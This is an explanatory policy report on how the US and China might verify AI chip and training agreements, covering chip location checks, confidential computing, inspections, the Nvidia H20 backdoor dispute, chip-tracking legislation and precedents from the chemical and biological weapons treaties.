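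The American laboratories had more success with China's civilian nuclear institute and other agencies. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, they helped to improve security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. This suggests that a civilian partner can keep some work going when a military one is unavailable, although Hecker does not know how many of the improvements reached China's weapons sites. Even this civilian cooperation has since weakened. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, reports that strategic competition has derailed official engagement on nuclear security, and that experts still talk unofficially.

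Frontier AI lacks most of the conditions that helped the Americans and Russians cooperate. China's AI industry is not collapsing and does not need American money to secure its models. The two countries' developers are close enough that a borrowed technique could change who is ahead. They also compete for customers as well as for military advantage, whereas Los Alamos and its Russian counterpart were not commercial rivals.

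The weapons laboratories also had decades of practice separating secret work from open science. Los Alamos ran a physics research centre outside its classified areas that received about 1,000 outside users a year, some from Chinese institutes. A frontier developer could set up a similar centre where foreign researchers work only with open models and published tests. But it would first have to decide which of its safety methods are dangerous to share, and AI has no agreed classification system for this.

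## Verifying an agreement when companies are seen as arms of the state

Rivals can compare safety tests without checking up on each other, but if they agreed to limit AI training, each would want proof that the other was keeping to the limit. When asked about a pause in dangerous AI development, Vice President JD Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too (quoted in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, 2026). Much of the proof would have to come from companies. If Beijing believes that Nvidia answers to Washington, it will trust a location report from an Nvidia chip about as much as a statement from the US government.

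### What there is to check, and who has the evidence

| Claim | Main evidence | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| The chips are where their owner says | Serial numbers, shipping papers, signals from the chips | Chipmaker, server builders, data centre operator |
| A training run stayed within a limit | Power use, logs, saved copies of the model | Data centre operator, developer |
| A model passed its safety tests | The model itself and the test records | Developer |
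| There is no secret data centre | Chip sales, power supply, satellite images | Chipmakers, power companies, governments |

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), an inspector would have to establish that a country's declared uses of its AI chips are true and within the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. A cheat needs only one gap, so the scheme is about as strong as its weakest part. The paper considers only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months, and a small team running a dangerous model on a few machines could escape most of the checks.

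Suppose an inspector is checking a developer's claim that it trained a model with 300 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens (pieces of text). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so this run would have needed about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The developer's data centre has 20,000 chips, each of which manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so over 90 days they could do about 6 × 10²⁵. The declared run therefore accounts for only about half of the capacity. The developer may have used the rest to serve customers or to train a second model in secret, and the inspector could not readily tell which without the developer's own records.

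An ordinary auditor can usually trust at least one party, such as the chip's manufacturer or the cloud company. Baker and colleagues assume, as a suspicious official in Washington or Beijing would, that chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and developers might all help their government deceive the inspector.

### The main proposals

| Check | Readiness | Whom the two sides must trust |
|---|---|---|
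| Location from signal delay | Demonstrated on Nvidia chips; feasible within about a year | The chipmaker |
| Records and sealed tests inside the chip | Parts exist, but probably not secure against a state | The chipmaker and its suppliers |
| Recorders on network cables | Design and analysis unfinished | Whoever builds the recorders |
| Power and heat sensors | Simple sensors, unsolved analysis | Whoever builds the sensors and analyses the readings |
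| On-site inspections | Established | The inspectors, and the records they check against |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Usable at short notice | Employees, to talk; inspectors, to keep to agreed questions |

**Location checks** rely on the speed of light. Modern AI chips can prove their identity with a secret key, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A server at a known location sends the chip a signal, and the chip sends back a reply signed with its key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. A reply from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up. But someone who extracted the key could use a decoy in Malaysia to reply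 in place of a chip in China.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate software-based location verification as highly effective and not invasive, though it provides little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. "Not invasive" reflects an inspector's perspective, and the chip's owner still has to believe that the software only answers location requests.

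**Records inside the chip** would show what the chip had been used for. It could sign a certificate stating that a particular model came from particular code and data. A related feature, confidential computing, lets two parties run a test without showing each other their secrets:

1. The developer supplies its model and the tester supplies its questions, both encrypted.
2. Each side reads the program that will run the test.
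3. The chip runs that program in a sealed area, so neither side sees the other's material.
4. Only the agreed result comes out, with a signature to show which program produced it.

Britain's AI Security Institute has tried confidential computing with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. The technology's weak point is its hardware. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions. Hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips would cost around $120 billion. Nvidia and Huawei have each built or announced confidential computing, so under a US–China agreement each government could end up relying on the other country's chipmaker.

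**Recorders on network cables** copy a sample of the data that chips exchange, so that an inspector can compare it with what the developer declared. The strongest version would require manufacturers to redesign equipment next to the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* proposes recording only at the connection between a data centre's chips and the outside world. This avoids the redesign and the need for a processor that both sides trust, but somebody still has to interpret the raw evidence.

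Power and heat sensors would estimate how hard the chips were working. The inspector could then take saved copies of a declared model, rerun random stretches of its training on other chips and check whether the results roughly matched. Someone might fake a training history that passes this test, a problem researchers have not fully solved. A secret project could also go undetected if it were small enough to fall within the sensors' margin of error.

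**Inspections** are the most familiar method, and smugglers have allegedly already tried to fool them. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with smuggling chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald report that the accused allegedly filled a facility with non-working copies of servers, with serial-number stickers attached, and that one of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors therefore have to check that machines run, but they can test a random sample. If 2% of the servers are fakes, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one.

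**Interviews and whistleblowers** rely on how hard it is to keep a large group quiet. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 named 287 contributors. If each of 300 people had an independent 1% chance of revealing a violation, the chance of exposure would be 95%. But a government could choose 30 loyal people and watch them closely. If that cut each person's chance to 0.2%, the chance of exposure would be only 6%. (The 1% and 0.2% figures are invented for illustration.) Ties to the state matter a great deal because an engineer who fears prison or holds a security clearance is less likely to talk to a foreign inspector.

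Governments would also use their own spies and satellites, which need no cooperation from the other side's companies. These are a useful backup, but if an intelligence agency gets information from a company's staff, the other government has a reason to distrust foreigners who want to meet those staff.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. It expects detailed limits on AI-enabled weapons to remain very hard to check. The report deliberately assumes that developers can train large models across many small data centres and that governments will use AI for secret work, which makes its conclusion more robust. Verification would still depend on equipment that nobody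 has built at scale and on governments wanting to install it.

### Nvidia's H20 chip

A dispute over Nvidia's H20, an ordinary commercial chip, shows how easily one government can see a company's technology as the other government's tool. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to comply with American export limits. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025 and lifted the block in mid-July. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors", hidden ways for an outsider to enter or control the chip.

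In its statement, as translated by TRT World (2025), the regulator referred to American lawmakers' calls for exported chips to carry tracking functions. It also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely were mature. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) also referred to the lawmakers' calls.

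Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act in May, and in July the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location checks. But the bill had not passed, and a proposal to add a function to future chips is not evidence that the H20 already had it. The bill was also meant to catch chips smuggled into forbidden countries, whereas the H20 was legal in China. The regulator inferred from what some senators wanted that the company might already have done it, which makes sense only if the company does what its government wants.

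After China summoned Nvidia over its H20 chips, the company denied that its chips had backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them", according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). A few days later, Nvidia's chief security officer argued against backdoors and kill switches in any chip, in a post aimed at Washington as much as Beijing.

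The denial did not end Chinese concern about the H20. On 10 August the state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian called the chip unsafe. Bloomberg then reported that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid it, especially for government work. Reuters reported the same week that American officials had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers to catch smuggling. The trackers were separate devices, not functions of Nvidia's chips, but they made the fear of American tracking harder to dismiss. In September the Financial Times reported that the Chinese regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China.

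Beijing had other reasons to discourage the H20. It wanted Chinese companies to buy from domestic chipmakers such as Huawei, and the Financial Times reported that senior officials had taken offence when the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on television that the United States was not selling China its best chips. The security accusation may have been a convenient way to do what Beijing already wanted. Even so, the case shows a problem for verification. A government can use the same accusation to reject a check it dislikes, and a company can't easily prove that a chip has no hidden function.

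### Where chip-tracking law stands

The Chip Security Act changed as it moved through Congress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relied on a statement from the House select committee on China, said the bill required location verification. But ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that this version did not require companies to install location tracking or remote shutdown, and accepted some existing business practices as security measures.

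By November the act was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, though the administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December congressional leaders agreed to put it in the final bill. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

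Nvidia required some customers to use chip-tracking software before the law did, although an industry group to which it belongs had argued that tracking was untested and perhaps technically infeasible. On 30 November 2026, days before senators questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, the company made its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for "neoclouds" outside the United States (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips). The software confirms the identity and location of chips for Commerce Department audits and covers more than 100,000 of them, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

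Fleet Intelligence has some reassuring features. When Nvidia introduced it as an optional product, its code was open, customers installed it themselves and it could not switch chips off (Jacobs, *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*). But it sends its readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs (TecnoAndroid, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*, 2026), and the readings are meant partly to satisfy the US government. A Chinese official can now say that the warning about tracking was right in substance, though the software is not evidence for the allegation about remote shutdown.

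Few of these checks will take place in China. Eastland reports that Nvidia has stopped selling the H200, the most advanced chip Washington allowed it to sell there, and has told investors to expect no Chinese revenue. The checks mainly target data centres in other countries that might pass chips to Chinese buyers.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest using export enforcement to test methods that could later support an international agreement. This is technically sensible but may backfire politically, since China would first encounter location checks as a way to deny it chips. The Commerce Department's shortage of staff makes this worse. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that exporters and private auditors do much of the checking, which would give American companies more work to do for their government.

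The checks could be less one-sided if accepting them gave China access to chips. Baker and colleagues point out that if inspectors could verify how a buyer used its chips, Washington might replace some bans on whole countries with narrower rules. The proposals in Congress do not offer China access in return for accepting checks.

### Remedies for hardware the other side made

**Joint or open designs.** Harack and colleagues doubt that a rival could ever confirm what is inside a leading AI chip, because the methods that might reveal its whole structure would destroy it. A separate recorder or sensor can be much simpler. The two countries could agree on one public design, watch a factory make the devices with older manufacturing technology, and take random samples apart. Publishing the code alone would achieve less. Anyone can read the code for the Fleet Intelligence software, but Chinese engineers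 could still distrust the Nvidia chip underneath it.

Each government could put its own meter on the same power cable. If the readings agreed, neither would need to trust the other's manufacturer. But the host would worry that the visitor's meter also recorded secrets, and conflicting readings might start a new argument. Baker and colleagues suggest dividing control of a small cluster of computers that tests a rival's model. The inspecting side supplies and operates the machines, so it can trust the result. The inspected side controls the building and everything that leaves it, so it can make sure no copy of the model gets out. This arrangement protects each side even if it believes every company on the other side works for the state, and it seems the most promising of these ideas.

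Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides would build and guard. A developer's own data centre would produce a short digital fingerprint of each model and its training data. Later, the developer would bring the full files to the neutral site, where a program would check that they matched the fingerprint and test them against the rules. The program would release only the result. The usual model for an international AI inspectorate is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines each of the agency's methods to see which could apply to AI.

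Having a neutral body run inspections does not always prevent suspicions of spying. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. Baker and colleagues also expect that a third-party inspectorate would take longer to set up and would lack the great powers' intelligence. As a compromise, they suggest that a national office hire citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

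If a violation has to get past three independent checks, each with a 50% chance of catching it, the chance of being caught is 87.5%. But if all three depend on the same company's chips, one hidden flaw could defeat them together, and the chance might be no better than 50%. Independence also depends on who controls each check. A government that can direct its chipmaker, cloud companies and developers can coordinate false reports from them, so three of their reports are little better evidence than one. A rival government would be safer with a location signal from the chip, its own power meter and interviews by a neutral inspector.

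China's complaint about the H20 covered both tracking and remote shutdown, and some verification proposals also combine them. Under one proposal, offline licensing, a chip slows down unless it regularly receives a new digital licence from the inspector. That would make hidden chips difficult to use, but it would also let a foreign government cripple a country's AI industry during a crisis. Baker and colleagues offer a milder version, in which the inspected country issues its own licences and the inspector only watches. An agreement without remote shutdown would be weaker at stopping violations but much easier for Beijing to accept.

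Whistleblower rewards look different depending on who runs them. A bill described in *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* would pay people who report chip smuggling between 10% and 30% of the resulting fines. Baker and colleagues also consider paying whistleblowers, but as part of a programme that both governments accept. If Washington paid people to inform on Chinese companies, China would probably see this as recruiting spies. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns more generally that people could misuse verification methods.

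### What happened in chemistry and biology

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that rivals can inspect each other's industries. Negotiators knew that almost any chemical plant could worry a suspicious neighbour, so they involved companies early. Industry representatives from many countries met government officials in Canberra in 1989 and backed a ban, and companies opened their plants for trial inspections while the talks continued. The main American trade association then urged the Senate to ratify the treaty.

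Companies had commercial reasons for this. The treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined, and the American association estimated that its members could lose about $600 million a year in sales if the United States did not join. Companies also wanted to separate their business from poison gas in the public's mind.

The Chemical Weapons Convention limits what inspectors can learn. Under "managed access", a host can cover equipment or restrict entry to particular rooms, provided it makes a reasonable effort to show by other means that it is not hiding a violation. Inspectors can also set their chemical analysers to a "blinded" mode that reports only substances relevant to the treaty. If a paint company has a secret ingredient, the inspectors learn only that it isn't a listed chemical. A sealed test of an AI model would work on the same principle.

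Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention work for an international organisation in The Hague and collect the evidence themselves. China has hosted hundreds of their visits, including some to state-owned plants. Verification therefore does not rely on a company's word, however close its ties to the Chinese Communist Party.

The system has limits. No country has ever used its right to demand a short-notice "challenge" inspection of another. American law lets the president refuse one on national security grounds and forbids inspectors from taking samples out of the United States. Routine inspections have worked better, but they cover declared plants and are not designed to find secret ones.

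Efforts to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention failed. States negotiated a protocol for more than six years, but in July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, saying that it would put national security and confidential business information at risk and would not catch cheats. Drug companies had feared that visitors could learn about valuable microbes or production methods. The government also had secrets to protect. Weeks after the rejection, The New York Times revealed that American agencies had secretly built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb for defensive research.

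The United States refused the draft, but other states, including China and Iran, also had their own objections to it. Biological weapons programmes are also harder to inspect than chemical ones. A militarily useful chemical weapons programme usually needs large plants and tonnes of material, whereas someone can grow a dangerous microbe from a tiny sample and destroy the evidence in hours.

Advanced chips are more like chemical plants than microbes, because a few companies make them, they are expensive, and inspectors can count them. A trained model is more like a microbe, because anyone who obtains it can copy it and hide it on a few small drives. A limit on large training runs, which need thousands of chips in one system, therefore looks easier to verify than a promise not to possess a particular model.

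The chemical industry also had a reason to want inspections that applied equally to its foreign competitors. Nvidia, by contrast, has accepted location checks under pressure from one government, for use in that government's audits, and it no longer expects to sell to the country those audits target.
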